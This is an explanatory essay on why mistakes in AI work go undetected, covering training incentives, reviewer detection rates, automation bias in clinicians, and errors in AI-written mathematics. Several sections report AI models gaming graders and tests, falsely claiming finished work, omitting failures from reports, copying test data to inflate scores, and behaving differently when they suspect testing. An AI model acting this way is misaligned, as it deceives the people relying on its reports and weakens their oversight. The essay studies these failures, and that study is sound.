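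Von Hippel thinks the error was discovered because BASF wanted to sell ammonia, and a process that made none was useless. Chemists also have to specify the temperature, pressure and catalyst, so if two of them follow the same recipe and get different results, one has made a mistake. But the designers of a failed social programme, or company directors whose strategy failed, can always blame some unexpected circumstance. The explanation doesn't fit every field, though. A reader replied that medicine is a natural science with obvious practical uses, yet has been notoriously slow to correct itself.

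### When slow correction is enough

Practical use can expose an error, but somebody has to rely on the error first. In the 1920s Fritz Haber tried to help pay Germany's war reparations by extracting gold from the sea. His laboratory found a method that would have been profitable if seawater contained as much gold as an 1878 article suggested. In 1923 he went to sea on an ocean liner, where his backers had built him a laboratory, and found less than a ten-thousandth of the gold he expected. The method worked, but the 1878 estimate was wrong, and it had gone uncorrected for 45 years because nobody's plans had depended on it.

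Haber lost years of work and his backers lost money, but they could all recover, and nobody had to repeat the mistake. Slow correction is usually good enough when the failure is plain, people can trace its cause, and they can recover from the loss.

Slow detection does more harm as AI produces more work. If a firm takes on 40 undetected errors a year and each lasts two years, it has about 80 in use at any time. With ten times the output, it has about 800, unless people find them sooner. The developer may have replaced the model by the time anyone reports a problem. Late reports can still help train its successors, and developers could collect more of them, for example by having a model ask a user after six weeks how its advice worked out.

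Ordinary correction doesn't help if the outcome never becomes clear, or if the first clear outcome is a disaster, as it could be after an overconfident safety assessment.

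## Does training reward AI work that only looks right?

Ordinary correction leaves unnoticed mistakes alone. Training might add to them, because the judges who score a model's attempts miss mistakes too.

In reinforcement learning, the scores for an AI's work may come from a person, a model of people's preferences or a set of software tests. Each misses some kinds of mistake and scores the work as if it were correct. Training strengthens whatever scores highly, so it can strengthen those mistakes even though nobody wants to reward them.

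Suppose a model's answers are 60% right, 30% obviously wrong and 10% convincingly wrong, and a judge approves the right answers and the convincingly wrong ones. After training, the model produces only those two kinds, in the same proportion as before, so the judge approves every answer. Accuracy has risen from 60% to 86%, but the undetected error rate has also risen, from 10% to 14%. On a harder task, the model might start with 10% of its answers right, 60% obviously wrong and 30% convincingly wrong. The same training would leave it 25% right and 75% convincingly wrong.

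Real training could turn out better, because a model may learn something general from its correct attempts. It could also turn out worse, because some judges prefer the wrong answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models learn the same bias because they are trained to predict those ratings.

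### The incentive to bluff

A model that doesn't know an answer can admit it or bluff. Suppose "I don't know" earns 0 points and a right answer earns 1. A wrong answer costs c points if the judge catches it, but earns 1 point if the judge mistakes it for a right one. If a guess has probability p of being right and the judge has detection rate d, bluffing earns on average:

p + (1 − p)(1 − d) − (1 − p)dc

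Suppose an AI's guess has a 30% chance of being right. A correct answer or an undetected wrong one earns 1 point, a detected wrong answer loses 3, and admitting ignorance earns 0. If the judge catches 20% of wrong answers, guessing earns an average of 0.30 + 0.56 − 0.42 = 0.44 points, which is more than admitting ignorance earns. If the judge catches 90%, guessing earns 0.30 + 0.07 − 1.89 = −1.52. The penalty deters this guess only if the judge catches more than about 36% of wrong answers.

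Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, analyse the case where the marker knows every answer. They asked a model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Some such errors start in pretraining. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues think models keep guessing after later training because most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Under that scoring, even a wild guess does at least as well as "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

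"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how sure it should be before answering, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. For a confidence target t, the penalty is t/(1 − t), which gives 3 for a target of 75%, though the paper lists 2. With a penalty of 3, answering raises the model's expected score only when it is more than 75% sure.

The proposal depends on the marker catching every error. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that AI graders, which several of the benchmarks use, may sometimes pass a wrong bluff. With the penalty fixed at 3, the confidence at which answering starts to pay drops quickly as the judge gets worse:

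| Detection rate | Answering pays above this confidence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 75% |
| 90% | 72% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 17% |
| 25% or less | any |

Developers could raise the penalty for answers marked wrong. At a detection rate of 5%, a penalty of 28 is just enough to deter the guess with a 30% chance of being right. But judges also mark some right answers wrong. If this judge did so 4% of the time, a right answer would earn 0.96 − 0.04 × 28 = −0.16 points on average, and the model would score best by never answering. Penalties therefore work much better for facts that somebody can look up, such as birthdays, than for work that is hard to check, such as strategy memos.

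### An experiment with human judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on whether training makes mistakes more convincing, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They paid people to judge a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The experiment used two small models, now long outdated, and later researchers found serious flaws in it.

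In the reading task, the model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests. The researchers already knew the right answers, so they could count how often people accepted wrong ones.

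They trained the reading model in two ways, once against a reward model that imitated people's judgments of such arguments and once against a reward model based on general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people relied on two or three simple tests of their own. These are the shares of wrong answers that people accepted, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

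| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made the models barely more accurate. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. Before training, the reading model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, it defended one answer consistently and made up more persuasive evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so the judges relied on their own tests. One of its wrong programs passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

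For comparison, the team trained other models with a reward for actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. That suggests the flawed reward was responsible, though it doesn't show that ordinary training uses rewards with the same flaws.

### What the critics found

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, began as an attempt to build on the experiment. When they reran the reading task, the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. The training code had cut each passage from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 482. Using another AI model's judgment, they estimated that at least 86% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given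 the passage, so it couldn't check answers against it. When the model can't find the right answer and the reward model can't identify it, training can only make the model's arguments more persuasive.

They then repaired the reading setup that used the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer base model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they put the missing-text problems back but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. It did not fall as the reward rose, though it had done so when they reran the original setup. The original pattern therefore depended on more than the missing text.

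This replication covers one of the three setups and had no human judges. The repaired model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody measured how convincing its wrong answers were. The programming task also had milder problems. Its code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. The critics said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programming.

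Wen's team replied in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that popular training software often cuts off long inputs, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitated judges with no time to read it. The point about judges is reasonable, since people often score work without seeing all the evidence. But a competent developer would give the passage to the model answering the questions, and the original paper had presented its setup as ordinary practice.

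Both sides accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The experiment is poor evidence of how much misleading behavior ordinary training produces. It is better evidence of what happens when a model can't do a task and the judge can't check its work, which is roughly when undetected errors are most likely.

### Models that follow the grader

Training can make errors more convincing even if the model does not detect that anyone is grading its work. The effect could be stronger if the model infers what the grader rewards and aims for that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a model that aims to satisfy its grader behaves just like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

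The team from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

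The researchers ran this test on versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On coding tasks, the later versions also sided more often with the grader on trivial style choices, such as whether to use double quotation marks.

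The comparison is good because the two copies differed only in what they had learned about who preferred what. But o3 is now an old model, and OpenAI did not release these versions. Safety training might reduce the tendency, or only make it harder to see. The experiment also changed what the model learned about the grader's preferences, not about the grader's ability to detect mistakes. Still, a model that follows its grader this closely would have little reason to avoid a mistake it expected the grader to miss.

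### Overselling in everyday use

Greenblatt's observations at Redwood Research, mostly from working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, suggest how such training might affect a released model. When Opus 4.5 left parts of a task undone, they were typically the harder parts, where it was more likely to fail and a program couldn't easily check the result.

In one case, Greenblatt asked a model to restructure some code so that operations could run without blocking one another and a user could interrupt them. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. The model's report called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. Another time, a model ran a script to set up some new computers. The script failed with error messages, but the model reported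 only that the job was done.

In a third case, models built a set of questions that were supposed to take several steps to answer, but the questions gave away the result of one step. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the model showed a neatly formatted sample without mentioning any problem, but it named the flaw immediately when asked whether there were any issues. Greenblatt almost never saw a model volunteer that it might have done a poor job, but also never saw one of Anthropic's models tell a direct lie that was obviously intentional.

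Greenblatt thinks this happens because developers grade hard-to-check tasks badly. A grader lowers the score for an obvious failure but may not notice an omission, so a model scores better by skipping the risky part without mentioning it. Something similar could explain why the models avoided testing their work from end to end. If failed tests tended to coincide with low scores in training, a model would learn to write narrow tests that it was sure to pass. This fits the bluffing calculation, since an unmentioned omission raises the expected score when the detection rate is low. But Greenblatt inferred this explanation from the models' behaviour and admits to "doing some psychologizing".

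These are also one person's experiences with an unusual workload. Greenblatt often gives models very hard tasks and lets them run unsupervised for a long time. Greenblatt expects people who work closely with a model on typical software to see much less of this. Some people told Greenblatt that OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, oversold its work less but was also less competent at loosely specified tasks.

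A small experiment from August 2026 measured how often models take one such shortcut. A developer who was using a language model to sort spam from genuine mail asked an AI assistant to add some fresh examples to the model's instructions. The assistant copied in messages from the developer's own test set, which raised the test score without making the filter any better at sorting new messages. The developer then gave a similar request to four models, 20 times each. Qwen3-coder copied test messages in 15 trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 11, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. The models disclosed the copying in only 2 of those 26 trials. One task and 80 trials are too little evidence to rank the models, but the request was ordinary, and a user who looked only at the score would have been pleased with the result.

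### Impossible tasks

Testers can detect faked success more reliably by setting tasks that nobody can complete honestly. Anthropic gives its models impossible coding problems and counts how often they try to cheat the tests. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reproduces the results from the system card, the safety report that a company publishes with a new model:

| Instruction | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 |
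|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about cheating | 45% | 45% | 40% | 37.5% | 45% |
| Told not to cheat | 25% | 37.5% | 27.5% | 20% | 12.5% |

Every figure is a multiple of 2.5%, which would fit as few as 40 attempts per model, so the smaller differences may be chance.

In tests for the system card of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, Apollo Research found that the model falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. Apollo found no deception by GPT-5.5 in its other tests of this kind. The 29% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 45%, because a model can cheat a test and admit it, or falsely claim success without tampering with the test.

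OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the highest cheating rate of any publicly available model that the evaluation group METR had tested, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Forkast describes an incident from the model's system card. The model edited a research draft to say it had computed and verified an equation when it hadn't, and a reader of the draft would have no reason to doubt the equation.

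GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, may be better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement says the model keeps track of the user's request and constraints as a task changes, which earlier models sometimes failed to do. But a model can do that and still falsely claim to have finished. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post on LessWrong, reports that Apollo caught Astra falsifying data labels in a simulated research task, but only 0.17% of the time. Anthropic's models improved on a more relevant measure, how often they give dishonest summaries of their coding work. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 did so 4.6% of the time in Anthropic's test, against 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6.

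A model may behave better in tests than at work. Forkast reports that when Astra reasoned at length, Apollo found signs in 41.1% of samples that the model suspected it was being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Even if the improvement is entirely real, it covers only failures that testers know how to count. An impossible task is one of the easiest to check, because every claim of success is false. Developers could eliminate such claims and still not know how often their models make convincing mistakes in strategy memos.

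### Mistake or misalignment?

The essay *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* argues that many of AI's apparent blunders happen because it learned the wrong aim. If a military drone shoots a child, it may have misread its camera, or it may have learned to shoot anyone in a hat because the soldiers in its training data wore hats and the civilians didn't. On this view, a model that makes up an answer is also misaligned, because it could have written "I don't know" but training rewarded guessing. A reader objected that by this standard any buggy program is misaligned. The objection is a good one, because if every side effect of a flawed score counts as misalignment, the label doesn't help anyone decide what to fix.

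When testers told Opus 4.7 not to cheat, its cheating rate dropped from 45% to 12.5%, so the model could refrain in most of those cases. It may still have cheated because it misread the user's goal as passing the tests. The o3 experiment is harder to explain as a misunderstanding or a lack of skill, because honest mistakes should be about equally common whatever the grader rewards.

A model's written reasoning can also help show whether an error was an honest mistake. Forkast reports that, in its reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol frequently described its strategies as cheating, but it played them down or omitted them in its summaries for users. That is clearly not an honest mistake, but it doesn't imply that the model had a separate goal. For example, when Anthropic caught Claude Opus 5 trying to get around restrictions, it concluded that the model was trying to complete the user's task.

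Asking the model about its work is less reliable than it seems. In the spam experiment, the developer complained after every trial that some of the new examples were identical to test messages. GPT-5 and Sonnet 5 had copied nothing word for word, but neither ever disputed the complaint, so a confession after an accusation is weak evidence. Greenblatt's neutral question about whether the model had finished is better, but a model, like a person, might notice a gap on rereading that it had missed while working.

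None of these methods would expose a mistake that both the model and its graders sincerely believe is correct. Suppose the people who scored its business advice also assumed that sales in Portugal predict sales in Brazil. The model would then make that inference whatever it believed about its grader. Telling it to be honest wouldn't help, and it would say no if asked whether the memo had any problems. Someone would have to know enough about Brazilian shoppers to see the mistake.

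## How many AI errors do human reviewers catch?

Even a specialist might miss an error in AI work, and missed errors aren't counted. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations, or made-up details, in 6.5% of responses from a medical AI called AMIE. The researchers found it reassuring that cardiologists overseeing the AI identified most of the hallucinations. But the 6.5% also comes from cardiologists, so it excludes any hallucinations they missed. The real rate would be 13% if they caught half of the hallucinations, and 26% if they caught a quarter.

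The error rate that reviewers report is the AI's actual error rate times the reviewers' detection rate (e × d). A low reported rate could mean that the AI makes few mistakes or that the reviewers miss most of them. Researchers can tell which by planting known errors or by comparing what two reviewers find.

### Planting errors

Suppose a firm hides 50 known mistakes in a batch of AI work and its reviewers find 30 of them. Their detection rate for mistakes of that kind is about 60%. If they also find 12 mistakes that the AI made on its own, the batch probably contained about 20 of those, of which about 8 remain.

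In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI that judges teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 videos and scored each on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores, from 1 to 5, with its reasons. They rated how far they agreed with each score and could change their own. The researchers had warned the participants that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had changed some of its scores by at least two points.

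The participants disagreed with 44% of the planted wrong scores and 10% of the scores that the AI had got right. They caught 29% of the planted errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four, which is the difference between the worst possible score and the best.

The false alarms matter more when errors are rare. If 50 of 1,000 AI outputs are wrong, reviewers with these rates would catch 22 errors, miss 28 and object to 95 correct outputs. More than four-fifths of their objections would be mistaken, and reviewers who kept learning that the AI had been right might reasonably start objecting less.

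The missed errors did little damage in this experiment because the participants had already scored the videos themselves and mostly kept their scores. They changed 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was right. Keeping their scores protected them from bad advice, but they also seldom acted on good advice. Directors reading a strategy memo often haven't already formed their own judgment, so they may lack this protection.

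Dong and colleagues altered 34 scores but counted only 26. They excluded errors where the experts had no clear consensus on the right score, or where spotting the error took knowledge from outside the video. They had to do this to know which answers were right, but expert disagreement and missing knowledge also make real work hard to check. The 44% therefore describes relatively checkable errors, and the rate for a strategy memo or a safety assessment could be much lower. Experiments with planted errors also can't include mistakes that nobody would recognise. However, reviewers at work may catch some errors that these participants missed, because participants in experiments have less at stake and often can't ask a colleague.

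### Comparing two reviewers

Another method works without planted errors. Suppose two people independently review an AI-written report. One finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 12 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 20, or 60%. If that reviewer catches 60% of all the errors, then the 15 on the second list are 60% of the total, which must be 25:

estimated total = 20 × 15 / 12 = 25

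Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors and a second, working independently, finds 15, including 12 that the first also found. The second reviewer caught 12 of the first reviewer's 20 errors, or 60%. If 15 is therefore about 60% of all the errors, there are about 25 in total. Together the reviewers found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 different errors, so about two remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

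The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to catch an error the first caught than one the first missed. But some errors are easier for everyone to catch. Suppose a report has 40 errors, 20 obvious ones that each reviewer catches 90% of the time and 20 subtle ones that each catches 10% of the time. Each reviewer finds about 20 errors, and about 16 are on both lists. The estimated total is about 24, roughly the number they have found between them. They would conclude that they had finished when about 16 errors remained.

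The problem is worse when neither reviewer can see some of the errors. Suppose the report in the first example also contains 25 such errors. Both lists stay the same, so the estimate is still 25, but the true total is 50. The estimate would still be 25 however many of these errors the report contained.

In the EduPanel experiment, all 12 participants missed an error in a video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The video said that DNA is copied during the first phase of division, but it is actually copied before division begins. The participants accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they watched the video, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it. The AI flagged the mistake, but comparing any two participants' lists of errors would not have revealed it.

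When reviewers have similar training, the estimate is closer to a minimum than a best guess. The estimate can also be too high if one reviewer checks the figures and the other checks the argument, because their lists will barely overlap even if they miss very little. False alarms also inflate it, since two reviewers seldom report the same one. A firm would do better to choose reviewers with different backgrounds and have both check everything.

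### Professionals given wrong advice

Much of the evidence on how people check automated advice comes from medicine, where researchers can use cases with a known diagnosis. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on such advice, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes the two kinds of error it causes: people follow wrong advice, or they overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it.

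A 2012 systematic review of automation bias by Kate Goddard and two colleagues, detailed in Goddard's *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), pooled four studies of clinicians, three of them about computers that interpret heart traces. Clinicians who saw a wrong computer output made a wrong decision about 54% of the time, compared with 42% for those who worked without the computer. The pooled estimate was a 26% increase in the risk of a wrong decision. Many of the clinicians would therefore have gone wrong without the computer too, and its advice accounts only for the difference between the two rates.

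A stricter test records each person's answer before and after the advice. In four studies that did this, clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. The systems could still be worth using, because in one of these studies the overall share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, even though 7% of answers changed from right to wrong.

These studies predate language models, which can generate arguments for their advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers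 deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

Physicians with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The averages cover all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors affected scores on only those three, the difference there was about 28 points. The training didn't fully protect physicians from the errors, but it may still have helped; there was no untrained group to compare them with.

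Pathologists did much better in a 2026 trial of an AI that reads lung tissue. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* reports that the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and that only 12 readings met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. The pathologists may have done better because they could judge the tissue directly instead of depending on the AI's account of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the decision. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

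### Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers can miss an error because they don't check, don't know enough, find a wrong explanation convincing, or have too much to read. These causes often overlap, but they need different remedies.

Many people don't check, or check only when something looks wrong. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, and 24% said they rarely or never did. Some said checking defeated the purpose of using AI to save time. Others had checked at first and stopped as they came to trust the AI. Goddard describes a similar pattern in older automation, where people monitored a system less carefully if it was highly but not perfectly reliable.

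About 11% of those who answered said they checked when a result looked suspicious or absurd, or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that these people may not check when the only errors are hard to spot.

University students describe similar habits. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 computer engineering students how they recognised AI errors. Many relied on noticing that an answer seemed illogical or unexpected. Some kind of active checking appeared in 46% of their comments, but about three in ten of those comments described checking with the same model, for example by asking it again. Checking this way can catch a random error, but as Wentworth argued, a model may repeat a mistake it is prone to. Both studies rely on self-reports, and people probably check less than they say.

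Some reviewers check AI work but don't know enough to judge it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. With right suggestions, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly and very experienced ones 82.3%. With wrong suggestions, the figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%. Experience helped radiologists catch errors, but even the very experienced ones got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong. The suggestions didn't come from a real AI, and most deployed systems wouldn't be wrong that often, so the exact figures may not carry over to clinics.

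People who lack expertise also struggle to tell whether the AI has helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 65 of 185 medical students became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy hadn't changed. Apparently they could tell that the AI had influenced them, but not whether it had made them more accurate.

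A reviewer may also start with the right answer and abandon it after seeing the AI's. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with passages from its sources. They rated whether each passage supported the answer before making a final choice. After seeing the AI's answers, they abandoned 23 right answers but corrected 110 wrong ones, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

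In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. When no passage seemed to support the AI, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%). When at least one passage seemed to support it, they did so in 8 of 23 (34.8%). The experiment required physicians to look at the evidence, and it misled them. A passage can be about the right disease without showing that the answer is correct. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't control which passages seemed convincing, so physicians who were already unsure of their answers may have been more likely to see support for the AI's answer.

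An explanation doesn't always make reviewers more likely to accept an AI's error. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each and used GPT-4's own mistakes instead of planted ones. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, gave the AI's top answer 80% of the time. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning did so about 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. The step-by-step group was also the most accurate overall, 12.2 percentage points above radiologists without AI. GPT-4 got between four and seven cases wrong depending on the format, so the groups didn't all see the same mistakes.

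The two results are compatible if an explanation's effect depends on whether readers can test it, a quality sometimes called error verifiability. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's output was easy compared with doing the task. A radiologist can check the AI's reasoning against the scan, but the directors had nothing to check the memo about Brazil against, even though they could follow every step. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance, though the physicians in Chanda's study did this and still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the AI was wrong.

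Questioning the AI can make matters worse. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When they challenged an AI's analysis, its replies defended the analysis more forcefully, with appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, the replies also included large amounts of data and analysis they hadn't asked for. Models differ, however. The cardiologists who used AMIE found that it corrected itself when they asked about a hallucination. Hila Lifshitz, a co-author of the consultant study, therefore overgeneralized when she told MIT Sloan that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised".

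Reviewers with too much to read may miss errors they would have caught with more time. Goddard's review links heavy workloads and time pressure to over-reliance. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained errors. They missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. epocrates reports that the physicians submitted 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without any edits, and that 75% of participants considered the drafts safe. Most agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload, but reading each one closely enough to catch the errors would add some of that work back.

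AI can also add to the amount of work that needs checking. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) describes a New York health system where software drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that staff never answered. An organisation like this could skim everything or check a random sample thoroughly. If reviewers examine 50 of 1,000 outputs closely and find three bad ones, about 60 of the 1,000 are probably bad, though with such a small sample the true number could easily be half or twice that. Skimming might catch more errors that day, but it wouldn't show how many were left. The sample would provide an estimate, though only of errors that a thorough check can find.

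## What do known cases in research and strategy show?

Researchers know where to look for errors they planted, but in ordinary work people learn of an AI's mistake only if something exposes it. For each known case, it therefore helps to ask who had accepted the work and what revealed the mistake.

### One sign error, three papers

The clearest cases are in mathematics, because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, and someone who finds a gap can usually convince everyone else. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in two others that depended on it.

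The error was public for less than a day, but it probably existed inside OpenAI for longer. The file name of one withdrawn paper includes the date 18 September, more than two weeks before the release.

By 10 October, 14 other proofs had needed repairs, which *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) calls normal for frontier mathematics. Together with the withdrawals, that makes 17 known faults in 722 papers, or about 2.4%. Like the cardiologists' count of hallucinations, this includes only what readers had found, in this case after four days of reading. One of the papers is 199 pages long. Another takes 62 pages to settle a famous question about which equations have solutions in fractions, and it relies on two more new results from the same release. Papers that build on one another also share mistakes, and one wrong sign led to three withdrawals.

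OpenAI had set the model about 4,000 problems and published results on fewer than a tenth of them. Presumably the model or the company had identified most of the failures before the release. So 2.4% doesn't estimate how often the model fails, even if readers eventually find every fault.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that about 45% of the papers came with some code in Lean, the proof-checking language. None of the three withdrawn papers did. This is weak evidence that Lean helped, because all three withdrawals trace back to one mistake, and a single mistake placed at random would have a 55% chance of being in a paper without code.

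In around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but readers who see that a paper comes with checked code may take its main result as settled.

Code that does match the claim is very strong evidence for it. The 199-page paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region where nobody could rule them out before. The Lean version states the theorem in nine lines and uses a standard definition of the function, so a specialist can quickly see what the computer has checked.

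### An answer that stood for six days

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) set AI systems ten questions that had come up in the research of its eleven authors, all mathematicians. They had solved each question with a proof of about five pages or less but had not put the answers online. In February 2026 they posted encrypted solutions and gave everyone about a week to try the questions.

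Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that a team tested AI systems on a set of maths questions and got a confident proof for every one, but only two were correct. The magazine described most of the outside submissions as "very convincing nonsense". Several had looked credible until the organisers released the solutions.

OpenAI spent the week running an unreleased model on the problems and posted ten attempts on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he and his colleagues believed six had a high chance of being correct. By 20 February, that number had fallen to five. OpenAI says in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it initially believed its answer to the second problem was likely correct, but now believes it is wrong.

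This work had more scrutiny than most AI output gets. OpenAI's researchers had the model go back and forth with ChatGPT to verify proofs, asked for clearer versions of some after experts commented, and in some cases picked the best of several attempts. They changed their minds about the second problem because of the organisers' official commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. The organisers already had a correct solution to compare with the model's, which nobody has for an open problem, so six days is close to the best case for finding such an error.

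The organisers didn't grade that first round. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that 30 mathematicians vetted the answers of four AI systems in the second round, and the best system solved six problems out of ten. For the third round, in October 2026, the organisers changed the scoring so that a wrong proof could lose points, while a blank or an answer labelled as partial scored zero on correctness. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this counts the burden of reading a wrong proof as part of the result. Kalai and colleagues recommended this kind of penalty to discourage bluffing, and here expert referees were available to enforce it.

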